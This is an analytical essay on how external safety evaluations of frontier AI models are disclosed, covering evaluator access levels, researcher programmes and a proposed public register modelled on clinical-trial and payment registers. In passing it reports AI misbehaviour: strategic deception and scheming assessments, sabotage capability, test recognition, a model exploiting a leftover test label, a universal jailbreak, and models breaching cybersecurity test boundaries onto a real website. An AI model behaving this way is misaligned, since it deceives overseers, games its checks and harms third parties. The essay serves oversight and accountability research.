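
Stanford awards points for disclosure rather than good conduct. A developer gets the relevant point if it admits that it does not know how its data workers are treated, or explains that its contracts forbid it to reveal what it pays for licensed data. This rule would be sensible for external studies too, since a developer that admitted a contract prevented publication would at least reveal that a study existed. But a company could also collect many points while doing little that an outsider would admire.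 A score for o3 is also a poor guide to what OpenAI publishes now, several generations of models later.

### What evaluators publish themselves

A system card usually covers one release by one company, while Apollo Research lists 16 assessments of three companies' releases on one public page. The assessments date from August 2024 to July 2026. Twelve are of OpenAI releases, three of Anthropic's and one of Meta's. Each entry gives the date, what Apollo assessed and its key findings in a sentence or two. According to the list, for example, an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any frontier model Apollo had previously studied, and GPT-5.3-Codex got near-perfect scores on tests of its ability to sabotage AI research.

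The entries omit the length of each study and most of the numbers. Many of the findings also compare a model only with other recent models. Apollo found GPT-5.2 broadly comparable to its contemporaries, and GPT-5.4 comparable to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex. It found no evidence that GPT-5.5 posed substantially more risk of catastrophic harm through scheming (secretly pursuing aims its developer did not intend) than earlier models including GPT-5.4, and it reached a similar conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol. All of these findings could be true even if the risk rose a little with every release. Readers would need scores on the same tests over several years to rule that out, but those would be hard to provide because models quickly become too capable for the tests to measure.

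METR has published much longer accounts. The full version of its GPT-5 evaluation begins with a note on independence. METR says there that it worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. It adds that this was not true of any other report on its website. The note affects how much weight a reader should give to the rest of the report.

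### When an evaluator reaches no conclusion

Apollo Research's list includes an unusual entry dated 5 February 2026. Apollo lists the alignment risks of a checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as what it assessed, but states under key findings that it "declined to provide any formal assessment".

Apollo included Opus 4.6 on the list even though it had no result to report. The entry lets readers distinguish a model that Apollo examined without reaching a formal judgement from one that it never saw. Briefly mentioning the testing elsewhere would have been worse than omitting the model, because many people would have assumed that Apollo had found no problems. Other evaluators can also see from the entry that there may be work left to do on this model. The favourable entries on the list become a little more believable too, because Apollo has shown that it does not give a verdict every time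 a developer grants it access.

The entry does not include a reason, which readers need in order to interpret it. An evaluator might decline because it had too little time or because the developer withheld something it needed, either of which would reflect on the developer. It might also decline because the model kept recognising the tests, in which case other evaluators' tests of it may be unreliable too. Apollo gave a useful explanation in its work on GPT-6 Astra, where it reported its measurements, said why they proved little, and quantified the problem.

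An unfinished check can matter as much as a refusal. After six hours of expert attack, AISI found a universal jailbreak in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a method of getting round the model's safeguards on any topic. OpenAI reported that it had fixed the problem and that its own external testing campaigns had confirmed that the final version blocked all verified high-severity jailbreaks for hacking. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* emphasises that AISI could not properly test that version. A card that reported only the flaw and the repair would be accurate, but most people would think AISI had approved the repair, so the card also needs to say that AISI could not properly test it.

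### Should developers decide what to report?

Developers have a reasonable case for flexibility. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* provides for involving external parties "where required or appropriate", which lets the company fit the testing to the model. Tests can also become unreliable. OpenAI retired two biology tests with the Astra card, one of them partly because some versions of the model had used a label left in the test software to infer how many correct answers to expect. A rule that fixed the list of tests could have kept OpenAI reporting a score it no longer trusted. AISI designed its test of attacks on shared software after AI models had carried out such attacks on real projects, so a reporting template written a year earlier would probably not have covered it.

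Some details would also be dangerous to publish. OpenAI describes the Astra card's account of safeguards as a public summary of an internal report, which contains further details that could help attackers.

Critics reply that companies also use this freedom to decide whether and when to report. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google promised to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and to be transparent about its risk assessments. Fortune (2025) reported in April that the company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, and that the card had still not appeared a week after a spokesperson called it "forthcoming". Google later published the card, then told Fortune that it would issue a fuller safety report once per model family. OpenAI issued no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying that it was "not a frontier model". Issuing fewer reports saves work, but an AI governance expert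 warned that versions adapted for coding or cybersecurity can behave very differently from the original model. If the report covers only the original, outsiders may have no published safety information about the version people are using.

Published results can also be hard to compare. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of how efficiently a model learns in unfamiliar puzzle environments, when it ran with proprietary software that rival developers could not use. With the benchmark's standard software it scored 62.7%, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC-AGI-3 tests ability rather than safety, but safety results also depend on a test's set-up, which may differ between two cards that report the same test. Limited access can also restrict which models an evaluator can compare. Apollo had to compare Astra's rate of test awareness with that of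 GPT-5.5, because it had never had access to the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model in between.

The critics are right about the basic facts, meaning those that do not depend on which tests a developer chooses. The critic on Mowshowitz's blog suggested that known testers could confirm Google's basic claims on the day of release, even if their careful reports took longer. A card could state in a few lines the evaluator's name, the version it tested, the number of days it had and whether it reached a conclusion. Some evaluators may have good reasons to stay anonymous, and the developer could then say so. Publishing these facts would not stop a company from replacing an outdated test, and it would rarely help a competitor or an attacker. OpenAI gave all four facts for Apollo's work on Astra, and it could have done the same for SecureBio's.

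## What would a public record of access grants show?

A system card can show readers who tested one model. They would need a record of access grants that covered successive models and included unsuccessful requests to learn who asked to test a model and got no reply, or which laboratories get free credits from the same developer every year. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish the rules of their programmes for researchers, but none lists successful applicants on its programme page.

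### How the credit programmes work

These programmes mostly subsidise access to models that anyone can already buy. OpenAI offers up to $1,000 in API credits that expire after a year. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, staff check that the applicant and institution are genuine and judge whether the proposal fits the programme's priorities. The listed priorities are fairly broad and include fairness and the effects of AI on society as well as alignment and misuse.

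Anthropic's programme is narrower and funds only work on safety and alignment topics that the company considers high priority (Anthropic, *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, 2026). The company sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week. It does not reply to unsuccessful applicants and reserves the right to reject anyone for any reason.

*Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* describes Google's Gemini Academic Program. According to the October 2025 version of the page, the programme was open only to people at academic institutions. Google still offered the programme in the June 2026 version, which Tech Dev Notes (2026) reproduced.

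| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Researchers at universities and other research organisations; nonprofits that do research | Safety and alignment researchers | Academic staff and PhD students |
| What they get | Up to $1,000 in credits for public models | $1,000 in credits for standard models, rarely more | Credits and higher rate limits |
| Who decides, and when | OpenAI, every three months | Anthropic, every month | Google, every month |
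| What a refused applicant hears | An email with the decision; no promise of reasons | Nothing | No promise of reasons; credits are at Google's discretion |
| Recipients listed on the page | No | No | No, though Google quotes two research teams that use Gemini |

The credits may matter less than an exemption from the developer's usage policy. Someone who studies jailbreaks has to send a model requests that its developer forbids, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic exempts programme members from its policy. However, an Anthropic employee who already collaborates closely with a researcher can ask for an internal review, and if it succeeds, the company labels the researcher's account as exempt. This exemption is valuable but costs Anthropic nothing, so a record that listed only money and credits would leave it out.

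Other grants are much larger or more specialised. R&D World reported that OpenAI would give up to 100,000 academic researchers free use of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* offers free use of a biology model, GPT-Rosalind, for defensive work such as tracking outbreaks and developing medical countermeasures. Listing up to 100,000 ChatGPT accounts separately in a public record would be impractical, and readers would learn little from it. A yearly count by country and field would be enough. Individual entries make more sense when somebody gets an unreleased model, weaker safeguards, internal documents or a substantial amount of money.

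### What each level of access lets an evaluator conclude

"Access" can mean very different things, so a record needs a standard way to describe it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. It combines these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each including everything in the level below.

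| Level | Model access | Information | Time | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Queries before release, including to versions without safeguards; the model's written reasoning | Topics in the training data, the system prompt, a description of the safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Whether the model has obvious dangerous abilities or weaknesses |
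| AL2, "grey-box" | Fine-tuning, control over how the model picks its words, the probabilities behind them, the responses of safety filters | How the developer ran its own tests; the deployed system's settings | At least 20 business days | A more reliable upper limit on the model's abilities; how well the safeguards resist targeted attack |
| AL3, "white-box" | Full view of the model's internal calculations and the ability to change them | Full internal reports and transcripts, detailed contents of the training data | More than 20 business days | The most accurate estimate of risk, including hidden abilities; whether the developer's own results hold up |

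The level of access affects what an evaluator can find. Suppose a model would give a particular dangerous answer one time in 100. An evaluator who can only ask questions, and asks 100 times, has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of never seeing that answer. If the answer is short and the evaluator can see the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word, a single query may reveal the risk. A model may also have an ability it does not show when asked. Evaluators who can fine-tune the model can test for this by training it on examples of the task and seeing how well it then performs.

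"We found no dangerous ability" is a much weaker statement at AL1 than at AL3, and readers can't tell which level of access the evaluator had unless somebody publishes it. Charnock and colleagues think developers could already offer AL2 without serious security risks. They are more cautious about AL3, because someone who can see inside a model may be able to reconstruct valuable parts of its design. In January 2026, they knew of no external evaluator that had tried AL3 on a closed model.

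A researcher who has only credits for a public model has less than AL1 access, because the safeguards stay on and query limits may leave the sample too small. Google's higher rate limits help only with sample size.

The level alone would still be too crude for a register. Charnock and colleagues point out that one kind of access does not replace another. A backdoor, hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off, is very hard to find by asking the model questions, even with the complete training data. The levels were also designed for testing models rather than companies, so they leave out some of what embedded evaluators negotiate for, such as interviews with staff. An entry should describe each part of the access separately and give the level as a rough guide.

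Some evaluators already disclose the access they receive. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it reported having access to the final model, a version without guardrails, the raw reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. The model access was roughly AL1. METR also disclosed, as it had in its GPT-5 report, that OpenAI had to approve the text.

### What the European code asks

According to Charnock and colleagues, signatories to the European code of practice are expected to give evaluators at least 20 business days for most evaluations before a model's release, along with the system prompt, training data, test sets and past results where the risk and the method require them. The code also calls for "appropriate" access to the model but does not define it. It allows for "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative". Charnock and colleagues use the three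 access levels to try to make these phrases concrete, but the AI Office could interpret the phrases differently.

Signatories commit to giving an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model after its release, including to the versions with the fewest safeguards and to the model's reasoning. They also commit to publishing their criteria for assessing applications. This goes beyond what the three programme pages offer. OpenAI publishes its criteria for awarding $1,000 in credits, but a university team could not learn from them how to qualify for access to a model without safeguards. Anthropic tells applicants that it reserves nonpublic models for "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships", and that its credit programme is not a way to get one.

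Published criteria would at least help researchers decide whether to apply. But the code does not require signatories to publish their decisions, so outsiders could not check whether a company had followed its criteria or, as Harrington and Vermeulen fear, had favoured convenient research.

### What a record could reveal

OpenAI and Apollo Research are in a dispute that a public record might have settled. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the research labs Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first embedded assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or the systems that control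 them. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more staff and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was pleased that the company had voluntarily chosen credible partners, but thought the programme fell short of Altman's commitment.

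In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, answered that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused. A dated list of requests and answers would show whether OpenAI turned Apollo down or the two were still negotiating, which outsiders can't tell now.

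Transluce has promised such a list for its own study. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it says it will report what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo also has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. These are good terms, but each evaluator had to negotiate them. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) define the terms of the agreement as confidential information. An evaluator bound by that clause could not describe its own access in a public register without OpenAI's permission, so a complete register would need either the developers' agreement or a law that overrides such clauses.

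A record that covered several years would show whether the same few organisations get most of the deep access. That may simply be because few groups have the skill and security to handle an unreleased model, but newcomers could cite the record when asking why they were not included. The record would also make the terms of access easier to compare. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI could give each assessor different amounts of time and access. Readers currently have to piece those differences together from several announcements.

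Refusals are harder to record. Anthropic could not write a considered explanation to thousands of applicants a month, and many of them would not want their rejections made public. But it could publish totals, such as the number of applications and awards for each research topic. If it funded one in five proposals on interpretability and one in 200 on the failures of its own safeguards, people would have reason to ask why. The gap would not prove bias, since weak applications could explain it. Totals would also miss researchers who never apply because they expect to be rejected.

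A public record would make financial dependence easier to see. OpenAI offers to pay all its third-party assessors, in cash or credits, and says that payment never depends on the results. Some decline, and Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. A useful entry would give the developer's share of the recipient's income as well as the sum, because a grant of $50,000 is trivial to a large university but could be a third of a small nonprofit's budget.

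Even an evaluator that takes no money from a developer can depend on it for future access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, said in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." The quote is second-hand and names no evaluator, but the incentive is obvious. A register could not record what evaluators chose not to publish, but over time it could show whether those who published harsh findings got less access afterwards. Apollo's public complaint suggests that fear of losing access does not silence every evaluator, and it will be worth watching whether OpenAI grants Apollo access again.

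### Who had which model

Safety incidents are another reason to keep records. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of cybersecurity tests at two external evaluators, AISI and Irregular. AISI identified 19 such events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest a model from another developer. In Irregular's case, a real website was affected. Both evaluators used configurations unavailable to ordinary customers.

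The owner of an affected system would want to know whose model was responsible, who was running it and whom to call. Investigators would want to know who else had the same version under the same conditions. Each developer presumably has this information about its own models, but nobody outside has all of it. One evaluator may be testing several companies' models in the same week, as AISI was. After the incidents, OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on the scope of risky tests, when it permits weaker safeguards and how evaluators report problems.

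Publishing all this immediately would be unwise, because a list of the organisations that currently hold models without safeguards would also help thieves. A regulator could hold the full entry from the first day and publish the sensitive fields once the test has ended and the evaluator has given up its access.

### Pooled funding

A public record would show which assessors depend on developers for money, but it would not reduce that dependence. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. It suggests that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At 2025 spending levels, that came to between $10 million and $50 million per company, which the paper compares to the fees that large American companies pay their financial auditors.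 An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and assessors who worked with only one developer would have to rotate after a set period.

The proposal draws on the collapse of Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions from it in consulting fees. Caroline Siegel-Singh, of the Federation of American Scientists, told Jefferson Public Radio that AI could repeat the mistakes of the bond-rating business before the 2008 crash, when bond sellers could shop for a favourable rating. She wants companies and governments to pool the money, an idea Anthropic has endorsed.

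Pooling would make it harder for a developer to punish a critical report by cancelling a contract. But if the developer can still decide which model the fund's chosen assessor sees and for how long, the assessor has nearly as much reason to stay friendly as before. METR takes no money from AI companies and still has this problem. To remove it, the fund would need the power to send its chosen assessor into a company on standard terms. Koivula and Tlaie ask only that assessors have sufficient access. More than 200 researchers and evaluators have since signed a letter that comes closer, urging developers to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff.

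A fund could also come to favour certain applicants, since most of its money would come from the companies and a handful of people would choose who got it. The register should list the fund's grants too.

### Data access under Article 40

In the EU, a public authority already decides which researchers get access to a company's private data. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users. A researcher who wants internal data to study a systemic risk, such as the spread of illegal content, applies to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. The applicant must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, show that the data will be secure, and commit to publishing the results free of charge. The coordinator in the country where the platform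 is established sends it a formal request if it approves the application.

The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, which it can do only by arguing that it does not have the data, or that handing the data over would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also propose another way to provide what the researcher needs. An AI developer that turns down an application to its credit programme doesn't have to meet a deadline, give one of these reasons or propose an alternative.

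The European Commission's detailed rules, which took effect on 29 October 2025, require national coordinators to publish an overview of each request on a common portal. The overview includes a summary of the research topic, the platform's name, a description of the data and the means of access. Anyone can therefore count the approved requests and see which platforms and subjects they concern. The researchers' names go to the European Board for Digital Services, on which the coordinators sit. Platforms must also publish a catalogue of the data that researchers can request. A similar catalogue from AI developers would be useful, because outsiders can't easily request internal safety tests without knowing that they exist.

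The portal shows little about refusals, because an overview appears only after a coordinator has made a request. The procedure is also slow for AI, where evaluators may get a few days before a launch, so it would suit research on released models or past incidents better than pre-release testing. It has been in use for little more than a year, which is too short to tell whether platforms will hand over useful data without resistance. The Commission has shown some willingness to enforce the wider article. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for several breaches of the Act, including obstructing researchers' access to public data.

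### What Open Payments has changed

The United States has a longer record of publishing companies' payments to the people who judge their products. A 2010 law requires makers of drugs and medical devices to report their payments to doctors and teaching hospitals, and the government has published them since 2014 in a searchable database called Open Payments. Each entry gives the company, the recipient, the amount, the date and the type of payment, such as a meal, a consulting fee or research funding. Recipients have 45 days to review the entries and dispute mistakes before publication. Companies can delay the publication of some payments for research on new products until the product is approved, or for up to four years, so that rivals do not learn what they are developing. A similar delay could apply to grants involving unannounced AI models, though four years would be far too long.

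Using the database, Sayed, Ross and colleagues (2024) found in *Industry Payments to US Physicians by Specialty and Product Type* that 57% of eligible physicians had received at least one payment between 2013 and 2022. The payments totaled $12.1 billion, and a small minority of physicians received very large sums. DeJong and colleagues (2016) linked the entries to prescription records and found that doctors who had accepted even one meal, usually worth less than $20, prescribed more of the promoted drug than doctors who had not. This does not prove that the meals affected prescribing, because companies may have bought them for doctors who already favored the drug. But the question would have been very hard to study nationally without the database.

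The effects on behaviour look smaller. Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2021), in *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians*, estimated that publication reduced payments by about 2% on average. The reduction was smaller for the doctors whom companies had paid most, presumably the ones who matter. But an earlier study by the same researchers found that prescriptions in three classes of drugs fell in Massachusetts, compared with counties across the border, after the state introduced its own disclosure law.

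Patients hardly use the information. Pham-Kanter and colleagues (2017) found in a national survey that 65% of the patients they could match to a doctor had seen one who took industry payments in the past year, but only 5% of respondents knew whether their own doctor had taken payments. Kanter and colleagues (2019) found that publication was associated with lower trust in patients' own doctors, whether or not those doctors had accepted payments, so it may also have damaged the reputation of doctors who took nothing.

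An AI register would probably attract similar readers, mainly journalists, academics and rival evaluators, and few ordinary chatbot users. That readership is enough to justify a cheap register with entries that are easy to download and compare. The evidence on trust suggests that the register should clearly separate free credits for a student project from a paid contract to test a new model, so that readers do not treat every recipient as compromised.

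### A sample entry

The companies and details below are invented. The developer would file the entry when it made the grant and update it when anything changed. The evaluator could correct or dispute the entry before publication.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and date | 2027-0148, opened 22 March 2027 |
| Developer | Larkfield AI |
| Recipient | Tern Evaluation Group, a nonprofit; staff names withheld |
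| How chosen | Invited by the developer; no open call |
| Question | Can the model help a novice plan a cyberattack? |
| Model and version | Lark 5, two pre-release versions, one without safeguards |
| Model access | Queries and written reasoning; no fine-tuning |
| Information | System prompt, list of safeguards, one-page summary of internal tests |
| Approximate level | AL1 for model access; below AL1 for time |
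| Time | 5 to 30 April 2027 agreed (20 business days); access worked from 8 April (17 business days) |
| Money and credits | No cash; credits worth $60,000 |
| Financial dependence | Support from Larkfield equalled 12% of Tern's income in 2026 |
| Requests declined | Fine-tuning, requested 29 March and declined 2 April; reason given: security |
| Right to publish | Tern controls the text; Larkfield may redact trade secrets and security details |
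| Earlier grants | Two since 2025, both followed by published reports |
| Incidents | None reported |
| Delayed fields | Model version and safeguards, given to the regulator at once and published on 3 May 2027 |
| Result | Report due 30 June 2027; if none appears, the parties must give a reason |

The last field matters most for missing results, because the entry would already be public even if no report followed. The other fields help readers judge the report once it is published. If Tern found that Lark 5 gave novices little help, readers could see that Tern had lost three days and could not fine-tune the model, so a determined attacker who managed to retrain it might get more help from it. Larkfield may have had a good security reason for refusing to allow fine-tuning. But Tern could not claim to have found the upper limit of the model's abilities, and Larkfield could not make that claim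 in its system card without contradicting its own entry.

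## How does selective publication mislead, and can a register prevent it?

Suppose ten groups test the same model for a serious safety failure. Six find nothing wrong and four find the failure. All six groups that found nothing publish their studies, but only one of the other four does. The developer uses its contract to block one report, another group decides its evidence is too messy to publish, and a third runs out of money before writing anything up. Readers see the failure reported in one of seven studies (14%), when four of the ten groups (40%) found it.

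The example is fictional, but some developers have this power, as Anthropic does over evaluators on its lowest tier of access. Even if nobody lies and all seven published studies are accurate and thorough, a reader could check every one and still come away with the wrong rate.

A register is a public list of studies, to which evaluators add each study when it begins. If they registered ten studies and published reports on only seven, readers would see that three had no report.

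| What readers count | No failure found | Failure found | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten studies | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| The seven published studies | 6 | 1 | 14% |
| The register, if the three missing studies found nothing | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| The register, if the three missing studies found the failure | 6 | 4 | 40% |

The register does not show what the missing studies found, so the rate could be anywhere from 10% to 40%. Readers who had only the seven studies had no particular reason to doubt 14%. With the register, they know that the true rate could be somewhat lower or nearly three times as high, and they know which three evaluators to ask about the missing results.

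A failure rate is also a crude way to judge a model. One well-run study that finds a way round a model's safeguards is reason enough to fix them, whatever six other studies found. The unpublished studies still matter, because each may have found a different weakness.

### How registration works

Registration can also limit a less visible kind of selection, in which an evaluator publishes its study but reports only the most convenient results. It can do this only if the entry includes a plan for the study, which researchers call preregistration.

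Tern, the fictional evaluator in the sample entry above, wants to know whether Lark 5 helps novices plan a cyberattack. Before its access begins, Tern files a plan to give 40 novices the same task, half of them with the model's help, and to have experts score the results. It also commits to calling the risk serious if the novices with the model score at least 20% higher than those without it. The register date-stamps the plan.

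The threshold matters because without it, Tern might find a 25% improvement and call it modest to protect its chances of another contract. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, requires developers to state what results would have significantly changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered this interpretation in advance, publicly or with a credible third party.

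Tern may still change its plan. If ten novices drop out, it can recruit ten more, but it has to explain the change, and the register keeps the old version beside the new one. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026), a step-by-step protocol for AI evaluations, stresses that registration still allows unplanned analysis. Registration lets readers see which results the evaluator set out to look for and which it found along the way. Finally, Tern must report by a fixed date, whatever it finds. If it abandons the study, it has to say so in the entry.

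### Did registration change the results of medical trials?

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. The main outcome improved significantly in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%), but in only two of the 25 published later (8%). All of the later trials and none of the earlier ones had been registered in advance on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's register. Registration required researchers to name their main outcome beforehand, so they could no longer measure many outcomes and then present whichever improved as the main one.

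More persuasively, researchers found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure in 12 of the 25 later trials. They might therefore have claimed success in almost half of these trials if they had been free to choose the headline result afterwards. Kaplan and Irvin picked large trials because researchers publish nearly all of them, so their study is evidence about selection within trials. It provides little evidence about whether a register brings unpublished trials to light.

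Kaplan and Irvin say their study does not show that registration caused the fall. Every later trial was registered in advance and no earlier one was, so nobody can separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. They could make some rival explanations less likely. For example, about the same share of trials used a placebo for comparison in both periods (60% and 64%), so the later treatments were not generally tested against stronger alternatives. Other explanations remain possible. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the Institute had become directly involved in nearly 80% of the trials.

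Comparing registered and unregistered trials from the same years avoids part of this problem, but the results conflict. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration* covered 486 published trials. Among those whose result could count for or against the treatment, 31 of 35 unregistered trials (89%) were favourable, compared with 251 of 390 registered ones (64%). *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs were as likely to favour the drug as unregistered ones. One explanation it offers is that companies registered the trials they expected to go well. In both comparisons, researchers who register trials may also differ from those who don't.

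Registration probably makes it harder to choose a flattering outcome afterwards, but the drop from 57% to 8% probably overstates the effect. Nor does registration guarantee an accurate article. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) compared the register with articles on late-stage trials in high-impact journals and found at least one discrepancy between the two sets of results in 74% of cases. Some discrepancies may have been trivial, but nobody could have looked for them without the register.

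### Trials that register and never report

US law requires the sponsors of many drug and device trials to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the last measurement of the main outcome. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, downloaded the entire register and identified 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported 1,722 of them (40.9%) on time and 2,686 (63.8%) at all, which left 1,523 with no results. The median time from the last measurement to reporting was 424 days, 59 more than the law allows. Companies did better than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, and the US government's own trials had the worst record, with 31.4% reported on time.

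The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could have fined sponsors more than $10,000 a day for each overdue trial. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement would have raised over $4 billion, but they found no sign that the FDA had collected any fines.

These figures suggest that the law works poorly but the register is fairly useful, because nobody could have counted the missing results without it. The three researchers' institute at Oxford now runs a website that names each overdue trial and its sponsor. The Bennett Institute's *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker* explains that if a sponsor does not enter the date on which a trial finished, the deadline runs from the date the sponsor had predicted, so it gains nothing by leaving the field blank. However, a sponsor can obtain a certificate that delays publication by up to two more years. ClinicalTrials.gov also does not disclose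 which trials the law covers, so the institute has to infer this from other fields.

Reporting is somewhat better in 2026. The FDA (2026) found that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered had no results in the register, compared with about 36% in the 2019 count, although the two analyses used different methods. In March it wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. Tidmarsh, who then ran the agency's drug centre, reported in *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity* that compliance had improved after clearer rules took effect in 2017. He noted that large companies generally outperform academic medical centres, and suggested that dedicated staff make the difference. The FDA still rarely punishes anyone. Its *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page lists eight formal notices of noncompliance, the earliest from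 2021, and no fines.

A result that is missing from the register may still exist elsewhere. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. Only 46% had results in the register, but researchers had reported 81% somewhere within five years, mostly in journals. An AI register would have the same problem if evaluators posted reports on their own websites and forgot to update their entries. Someone would have to search outside the register before concluding that a study was unreported.

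### The European rule on food-safety studies

Companies that want to sell a pesticide or a genetically modified food in the European Union submit safety studies with their applications, and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses them. A company could therefore commission five studies and submit only the three most favorable. The EU now has a penalty for this that doesn't involve a fine.

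The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1381* (2019) aims to stop companies from hiding studies. A company must notify EFSA "without delay" of every study it commissions to support an application, giving the study's title and scope, the laboratory, and the start and planned end dates. EU laboratories must separately notify EFSA of the same studies and name the company that commissioned them. A company could therefore hide a study done in the EU only if the laboratory also broke the law.

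A notice counts as late once the study has begun. An application is inadmissible if it relies on a study that the company failed to notify as required without a valid excuse. The company may notify the study and apply again, but the authorities then wait six months before they begin checking the new application. A company that notified a study and then left it out of its application faces a similar penalty, and must submit all the notified studies and wait six months. If EFSA discovers the omission during its assessment, it suspends its deadline until six months after it receives the missing data.

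Some excuses are reasonable. CLE (2022), which represents pesticide makers, pointed to studies that a company began for another market before deciding to sell in Europe. For pesticides, the authority judges the company's reasons for any data missing from notified studies, according to EFSA's *Process and responsibilities for study notification of pesticide dossiers* (2023).

Six months of lost sales may worry a company more than a fine that the regulator seldom imposes. But the public sees the notices only after the company has applied and EFSA has decided what to disclose. If bad early results lead the company to drop the product, it never applies, and the notices stay private.

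### What an AI register would need

AI developers face no comparable duty, and few evaluators register their plans voluntarily. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how test conditions affect safety scores, calls preregistration "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a framework for reporting AI tests, includes a field for preregistration. According to the funding proposal *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, that field was empty for all 635 benchmarks checked. But Carro and colleagues note that AISI uses preregistration and says it speeds up the work.

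AI evaluators have at least as much room for selection as medical researchers. *Safety Under Scaffolding* lists 29 kinds of analytic choice and finds that the scoring method alone could create or reverse an apparent safety finding. Carro and colleagues complain that recent system cards give very little information about whether the developer ran other tests and left them out.

Ordinary preregistration offers weak protection here, because anyone can query a released model in minutes. A researcher could try twenty prompts, find one that gives the desired result, and then "preregister" it. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering the plan and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards, which nobody could have tried beforehand. They tested this proposal on questions with known answers. In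 one test, models judged whether AI had written a set of peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. They counted a set-up as rigged if it attributed at least 3% of the reviews to AI.

Across 20 models and 11 set-ups, 73.9% of the rigged results on this task disappeared on the next model, as did 72.7% on a second task about food diaries. Thomas and colleagues then followed their own advice and registered the experiment. Of the seven set-ups that had produced a false result on the previous model, six did not produce one on Grok 4.20, the first eligible new model.

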